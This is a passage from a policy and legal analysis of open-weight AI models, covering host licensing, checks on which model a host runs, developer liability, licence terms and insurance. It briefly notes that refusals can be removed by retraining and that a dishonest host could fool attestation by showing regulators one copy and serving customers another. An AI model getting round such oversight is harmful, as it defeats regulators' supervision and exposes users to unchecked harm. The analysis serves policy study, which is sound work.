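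Small hosts are a harder problem. Ansari cites work by Alexander arguing that efficient open-weight models have made control through a few large cloud companies partly obsolete. This is clearly right for models that fit on a personal computer, but less convincing for the largest ones. Running one copy of Kimi K3 on 24 H100s would cost about $420,000 a year, assuming $2 per chip per hour, so the company in B would need many paying customers or a rich backer. Licensing could reasonably start with hosts of the most capable models and leave small models to other laws.

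### Large clouds and free speech

Licensing tends to favour companies that can afford lawyers. If meeting the conditions cost every host 60,000 euros a year, a host with revenue of 600,000 euros would spend 10% of it on compliance, while one with revenue of 60 million would spend 0.1%. The November rule also favours American cloud companies, which can bring chips to their own data centres in Singapore without a licence, while Singaporean competitors have to apply for one.

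A market with a few large hosts would be easier to supervise, and those hosts could pay for the harm they caused. But governments could more easily misuse their control over it, and customers who chose open weights to avoid depending on one supplier would lose part of that benefit. Lighter conditions for small hosts would help if owners could not split a large host into several small ones. Regulators could adapt the rule's tests of linked data centres and ultimate parents to prevent such splitting.

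Requiring hosts to run only approved models raises a First Amendment question in the United States. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include free-speech protections anyway. American courts have long distrusted requirements to get official permission before publishing. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film-licensing case, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly and seek a prompt court ruling.

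A licence to host is easier to defend than a licence to publish weights, because it still lets anyone download a model and run it privately. The approved list is the hardest part of the scheme to defend, because an authority that refused a model over its political answers would be censoring speech, even if it called the decision a safety measure. A list of banned versions with known dangers would interfere less with lawful use, but the company in B could keep making new versions that weren't on it.

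### Whether anyone could check the conditions

An authority can confirm most of the paperwork without special technology. It can ask an insurer whether a policy is valid and telephone the local representative. It can also make test purchases to see whether a host identifies its customers. It is harder to find out which model is running, where it is running, and what the host does with requests.

The authority could use the speed of light to check where a chip is. A signal in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a challenge within 10 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 2,000 kilometres in total, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres from the sender. The chip would have to sign its answer with a secret key that only it holds; otherwise a nearby computer could answer in its place. A slow answer proves little, because a network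 can be slow for many reasons. The test also can't show what the chip is being used for.

To check which model a host is running, the authority could require attestation, in which the hardware produces a signed report of the software and weights it has loaded. Comparing this report with the authority's list of approved models would reveal even small changes to the weights, but it would also flag many harmless changes, such as storing the numbers less precisely. A dishonest host could also pass the check by running the approved copy on one machine for the authority and an altered copy on another for customers.

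Ansari assessed 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on models in use, and found that 15 already have a commercial technical basis at a major provider, though this doesn't mean they work well enough for regulation. The ratings hold only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has low or medium technical ability. None of the methods was adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. The ratings are Ansari's own informed judgment, based on documents from four vendors. A second person rechecked seven of them, agreed exactly on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. Nobody has yet tested the methods together on hosts that were trying to cheat.

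Retraining defeats any safeguard inside the model, but Ansari notes that controls outside it can survive. The company in B can remove a model's refusals in minutes, but this does not affect a data centre's identity checks or a filter that someone else operates. Licence conditions are therefore more reliable if the owner in C carries them out.

Logging also raises privacy problems. Ansari cites work by Bernabei and colleagues on such problems in supervising computing, and expects them to be worse for individual requests than for training runs. A training run reveals something about one company's plans, while logged requests can include patients' symptoms and clients' secrets. The authority could require hosts to encrypt their logs, delete them after a few months and open them only with a court order. But the authority would not find out whether a host had kept its logs until the authority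 needed them, unless it opened test accounts and later asked for their records.

For the largest models, inspecting the host in person may be simpler than any of these techniques. Each model runs on at least 24 chips, which need a site and a power supply and have an owner who bills customers. An official in C could check the machines, copy the weights and compare them with the version the host had declared, without B's permission.

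## Liability of the developer that releases the weights

A country could make the developer in A pay for harm that others cause with its weights, instead of supervising hosts. The developer would then have a financial reason to be careful before release, and victims in E could sue a richer defendant than the company in B. But the developer would be liable for a version of the model that others had modified and were running on their own machines.

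### Arguments for and against suing the developer

The developer is usually easy to find, because its name is on the release. It often has money, since training a leading model is expensive. It is also the only party that can test the model before anyone else has a copy, and a precaution it takes then carries over to every copy.

Suppose forty hosts like the company in B run altered versions of the same model. Each has a 2% chance per year of causing 10 million euros of harm, so the total expected harm is 8 million euros a year. If the developer could cut this by a tenth by removing hacking material from its training data, it would prevent 800,000 euros of expected harm a year. Even if the removal cost 2 million euros, society would recover that in two and a half years.

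After release, however, the developer can't monitor, repair or withdraw the copies that others run. Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that this matters for malfunctions as well as misuse. If a chatbot turns out to encourage suicidal users, the developer of a closed model can correct it or direct those users to help, but an open-weight developer can't do this for copies run by others.

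The developer may also be out of reach. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) notes that authorities in 13 jurisdictions investigated DeepSeek after January 2025, but that anyone could still download its weights.

The developer may still be liable after losing control of the model, because it chose to give up that control. A court can't fairly blame the developer for failing to switch off B's copy, but it can ask whether releasing the model was reasonable, given the model's abilities and how much it had been tested.

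### Fault or strict liability

For general-purpose models, Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability, so a developer would pay only if it had been careless. In one of the article's examples, a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay because its model taught programming effectively. In another example, a university carelessly retrains a developer's weights to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets a wrong diagnosis. Ramakrishnan thinks the university may have to pay, but that the developer shouldn't have to unless it had reason to expect the university to be careless.

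Strict liability also makes a developer pay for all the harm from its model while it earns only part of the benefit. Suppose the developer in A makes 5 million euros a year from its own service, and the free copies are worth 50 million to everyone else. If the expected harm is 8 million, the developer would lose 3 million a year under strict liability and might keep its weights private, although the benefits exceed the harm by 47 million. Under negligence, a careful developer could still publish the weights. For a model unusually good at attacks, the harm could exceed the benefits, and strict liability would rightly discourage the release.

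Ramakrishnan is open to a stricter rule for extreme behaviour, such as a chatbot that confirms a user's psychotic delusions, and would at least let a jury infer carelessness from such behaviour without further proof. That would help people harmed by A's original model. It would help much less once the company in B had altered the model, because the alteration could explain the behaviour just as well.

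### The hurdles a victim has to clear

No court appears to have decided whether a developer must pay for harm done with an altered copy of its weights. Most of the detailed legal writing concerns American negligence law, though courts elsewhere ask broadly similar questions.

Victims who sue the developer have to show that it owed them a duty of care. American law generally requires people to take reasonable care when their conduct creates a risk of physical harm, and this can include conduct that makes someone else's crime possible. In 2008 Florida's highest court held that an organisation storing anthrax had to guard against its theft and criminal use. But judges exempt many ordinary business activities. Car dealers, for example, don't have to check whether their customers have a driving licence. Whether publishing weights is closer to storing anthrax or selling cars probably depends on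 what the model can do.

The victims then need to show that the developer was negligent or that the model was a defective product. Negligence could include failing to test the model with its refusals removed, leaving dangerous material in the training data, or releasing a model that no reasonable company would have released. American courts disagree about whether software is a product, although a federal court in Florida accepted in 2025 that a chatbot was one. American product liability also requires a commercial sale or distribution. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer arguably meets this requirement if it gives away weights to promote its other business, but almost certainly doesn't if it has no commercial motive. The EU's exemption for free software raises a similar question.

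**Causation after modification.** The developer is liable only if its carelessness caused the victims' harm. If the victims complain that the developer trained its model to refuse too weakly, they will probably lose, because whoever modified the model would have removed stronger refusals just as easily. If they complain that the developer left in hacking skills it could have removed, the modification matters less, because it only uncovered an ability the developer had supplied. The developer can still argue that the criminal would have used another open-weight model.

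American courts sometimes relax this requirement. In a 1998 case, Calabresi, by then a judge, ruled that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may find that the negligence caused it. A court that followed this rule could let the claim against A proceed without proof of exactly what the criminal would have done otherwise.

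**Foreseeability of misuse.** A developer can't foresee everything people will do with a general-purpose model. But it can reasonably be expected to foresee that someone will modify the model to stop it refusing requests, given the thousands of "uncensored" models on Hugging Face. A third party's crime doesn't automatically excuse the developer if the risk of that crime is what made the release careless.

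American negligence law generally doesn't compensate purely financial losses, which may make up most of the 10 million euros in the example. Ramakrishnan wants courts to make an exception when a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing. A disclaimer in the model's licence is a weaker defence here because the victims never agreed to the licence.

**Jurisdiction.** A court in E needs a legal basis for hearing a case against a foreign company. An American court usually requires that the company directed its business at the state concerned and that the claim relates to that business. These requirements are easier to show if the developer sells subscriptions in E than if it only uploads the weights to a repository abroad, but the developer can still argue that the harm came from B's service, not its own.

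If the developer has no property in E, the victims have to ask a court in A to enforce the judgment. That court applies its own law and any treaty between the two countries, and it may refuse, as the English courts refused to register the Spanish judgment over the Prestige.

The next table applies these hurdles to the developer in A.

| Hurdle | Developer has assets in E | Developer has no assets in E |
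|---|---|---|
| Duty | It will contest this fully, because it has something to lose | It may not appear, so the court may hear only the victims' side |
| Negligence or defect | The court can put pressure on it to produce its test records | Victims depend on published documents and their own tests |
| Causation | Experts for both sides can compare A's version with B's, if B kept a copy | Victims can still download A's version, but get no help from A |
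| Foreseeability | Internal risk assessments may show what it expected | The many altered models online are the main evidence |
| Damages | Much of the financial loss may not qualify | The same limit applies |
| Jurisdiction | Likely if it sells in E and the claim relates to those sales | Doubtful if it only published the weights |
| Enforcement | Victims can collect up to the value of the assets | Victims need the help of a court in A |

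Victims must clear all seven hurdles, so their overall chance of recovering money is much lower than their chance at any one hurdle. Suppose they have a 70% chance at each of the first five and, if the developer has enough assets in E, a 90% chance at each of the last two. Their overall chance is then about 14%, so a claim for 10 million euros is worth about 1.4 million before legal costs. If the developer has no assets there, and the last two chances are 50% and 10%, the claim is worth about 84,000 euros, and few lawyers would take it.

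These invented odds also show why liability may do little to make the developer careful. If it expects to pay for only 14% of the harm that better filtering would prevent, the filtering saves it about 110,000 euros a year and takes 18 years to recover its cost. Hosts would have replaced the model long before then. Developers could also reduce their exposure by keeping money and offices out of E, so the rule would most burden those that had invested there.

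### California's attempt to extend the duty to altered models

In 2024, California's legislature passed a safety bill, SB 1047, that would have settled some of these questions, but it did not become law. Choi (2024), in *Shifting the focus of AI liability from the systems to the builders*, quotes the developer's duty under the bill as "reasonable care to avoid producing a covered model or covered model derivative" that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The word "derivative" would have extended the duty to altered copies, so a developer could not have avoided responsibility by blaming whoever modified the model.

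The bill would not have helped the victims in the example. It targeted catastrophes, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and the state's attorney general would have enforced it.

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue in *Untangling AI Openness* that frontier open-weight models could not have met the requirements in California's SB 1047 for monitoring and other measures after release, so the bill would have prevented such releases instead of making them safer. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it judged models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them. SB 53, which California passed a year later, kept reporting duties for developers but dropped the duty of care.

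### Whether openness should protect a developer

Choi, a law professor, thinks that making a model free and open should not change liability. *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi, 2026) compares open-source AI with charities, which American courts once shielded from lawsuits. Courts have since abandoned that protection because a generous purpose doesn't make carelessness harmless. *Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) draws the same lesson from donated food and blood. Judges gave food donors no special treatment, and legislatures later gave them only limited protection.

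The argument is persuasive, especially when applied to a company that gives away weights to attract customers, but it only removes a defence. The victims in E would still have to overcome every obstacle listed in the table.

Nobel and colleagues would treat the parts of an AI system separately. They observe that publishing weights is irreversible but may currently carry the least legal risk, because the developer can say it no longer controls what happens. Publishing safety tests and operating records carries more risk, because plaintiffs can use them as evidence. They would reverse these incentives by penalising reckless releases of dangerous components and protecting developers that publish what auditors need. They also warn that a crude version of this would ruin small projects that can't afford a lawsuit. Their proposal leaves open which weights count as dangerous, the question a court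 would find hardest.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) describes documentation as a way for developers to protect themselves. American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, which can be stricter than usual industry practice. In a 1932 case, the court held that a tugboat owner had breached its duty by not carrying a working radio, though few tugboats had one. Voluntary standards for managing AI risks can therefore influence what a court expects, and a developer is in a better position if it has followed them and documented doing so. Moonshot's effort to measure and reduce the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro could count in its favour, and against a competitor that made no such effort.

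A developer's own documents can also be used against it, because a test showing that a model writes working exploits proves that the developer knew about the danger. Ramakrishnan worries that liability will discourage companies from looking for risks, and concludes that governments also need to require testing beforehand. A defence based on documented care would work better if it required specific tests, including tests of the model with its refusals removed, because a developer could otherwise document only tests that are easy to pass.

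Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a "safe harbor" that would protect AI companies from antitrust law when they cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. The proposal's summary doesn't offer protection from injured people's claims, but the evaluations could still produce evidence about whether a developer had been careful.

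*Responsibility follows control*, a 2026 essay by the founder of the website software Drupal, proposes dividing duties according to what each party can decide. Developers would answer for testing and release, repositories for the origin and integrity of files, product builders for what a system may access and do, and users for deliberate misuse. The essay compares this to road safety, where carmakers, drivers and bars that serve drunk customers each have their own duties. Governments would block a release only if it made catastrophic harm much easier and blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger.

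This is a sensible way to decide who should prevent harm, but it doesn't ensure that anyone can pay for the harm that occurs. In the example, the company in B controlled the alteration and the service, so it would bear most of the responsibility, but it has almost no money. Making the developer cover that company's share requires a further reason, such as the developer's ability to spread the cost over many customers.

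### What a licence can require of hosts

Developers can already impose conditions on hosts by contract. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 requires a company that sells direct access to the model, or to an altered version of it, to have a separate agreement with Moonshot if the company and its affiliates take in more than 20 million dollars in any 12 months. The requirement doesn't cover routers that only pass on requests, or products that use the model for specific features.

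The condition was new. According to Willison (2026), the licence for Kimi K2, released in July 2025, added only a requirement that very large products display the model's name. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls the new threshold "comically low" and notes that almost all cloud platforms that resell models exceed it. Moonshot can therefore get most large hosts to negotiate.

The published licence contains no specific safety duties, but it requires users to obey applicable laws. If E introduced duties for hosts, a host that broke them might also breach Moonshot's licence, which would give Moonshot a reason to act against it. In its separate agreements, Moonshot could also include safety terms such as the customer checks, incident reports and insurance that a host licence could require.

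Such terms would mostly bind companies that are already fairly careful. If the company in B had revenue of 600,000 euros a year, it would be far below the threshold and could use the model without talking to Moonshot. Lowering the threshold to zero would make the terms apply to the company, but Moonshot would still have to find it and sue, possibly in a country where it is unclear whether copyright protects weights. Moonshot's best leverage over large hosts is probably early access to its next model, but the company in B doesn't need that because it can wait for the public weights.

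Developers also have reasons not to ask for safety terms. Checking compliance costs money, and supervising hosts badly might give victims a new ground for suing the developer. Victims usually can't enforce the contract unless it gives them that right. A law could require developers of the most capable models to include certain terms and let injured people rely on them.

### What insurers cover and exclude

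Insurance could let a developer pay more than its own assets allow, but insurers have been reducing their cover for AI risks. In January 2026 the insurance-data company Verisk introduced three standard clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. Carrier Management (2026) reports that the broadest clause, which applies to general liability policies, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover professional mistakes and company directors.

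The general liability exclusions would matter less in the example than they seem to, because those policies don't normally cover a business's purely financial losses. Exclusions in professional (errors and omissions) policies matter more, and Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports that these are spreading too.

It is unclear how many policies contain the exclusions. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the American insurance agents' association Big “I”, describes an analysis of more than 40,000 forms that insurers filed with state regulators between January and late April. About 40% of the generative-AI exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay for large losses after ordinary cover runs out. Regulators had rejected fewer than 1%. But insurers often file a clause just to have it available. Many other policies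 don't mention AI, and *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a warning that this could lead to disputes over claims.

Some insurers see an opportunity in covering AI risks. Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes a policy from the start-up Testudo that covers injuries, property damage and financial losses caused by AI output. Testudo designed the policy for businesses that use other companies' AI systems. At launch, it did not plan to insure AI developers or companies that modify foundation models, so neither A nor B could have bought this policy, though the travel agency might have.

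Even the richest developers can't insure against every loss. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic incident could exceed the capacity of the insurance market. Its insurance also hadn't fully covered a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Developers therefore couldn't comply with a law requiring unlimited cover, because nobody sells it. Requiring them to insure a fixed amount, as tanker owners must, would be more realistic.

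### Whether liability changes what developers release

Opponents of developer liability expect it to keep useful models off the market. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that uncertain liability burdens open developers more than closed ones, because they can't control what others do with their models. It lists five states, including California and New York, that had tried to codify or expand developers' liability for misuse or modification. The Volokh Conspiracy, an American law blog, adds that if AI companies can't get insurance, the richest may be able to cover their own losses while new competitors can't. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes government action to build up an insurance market.

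There is little evidence that liability has already changed releases. AI Frontiers notes that OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was less capable than the leading closed models, and that Meta delayed its largest open model and suggested keeping future models closed, citing safety concerns. Neither example shows that fear of lawsuits was the reason. Commercial interests could explain both decisions, and Meta later planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. SB 1047 never took effect, so nobody can compare releases before and after it. Moonshot reduced its model's hacking skills even though no court is known to have ruled against a developer for this kind of harm, which suggests that reputation or government pressure can also make developers careful.

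Vaccines are a more informative comparison. Ramakrishnan thinks liability probably drove some useful vaccines off the American market. He cites research which found that new vaccines appeared and prices partly stabilised after Congress passed a law shielding manufacturers from most lawsuits. The law also created a programme to compensate injured people, paid for by a tax on each dose. Shielding open-weight developers without a similar fund would protect releases, but it would leave the victims in E with a claim against the company in B.
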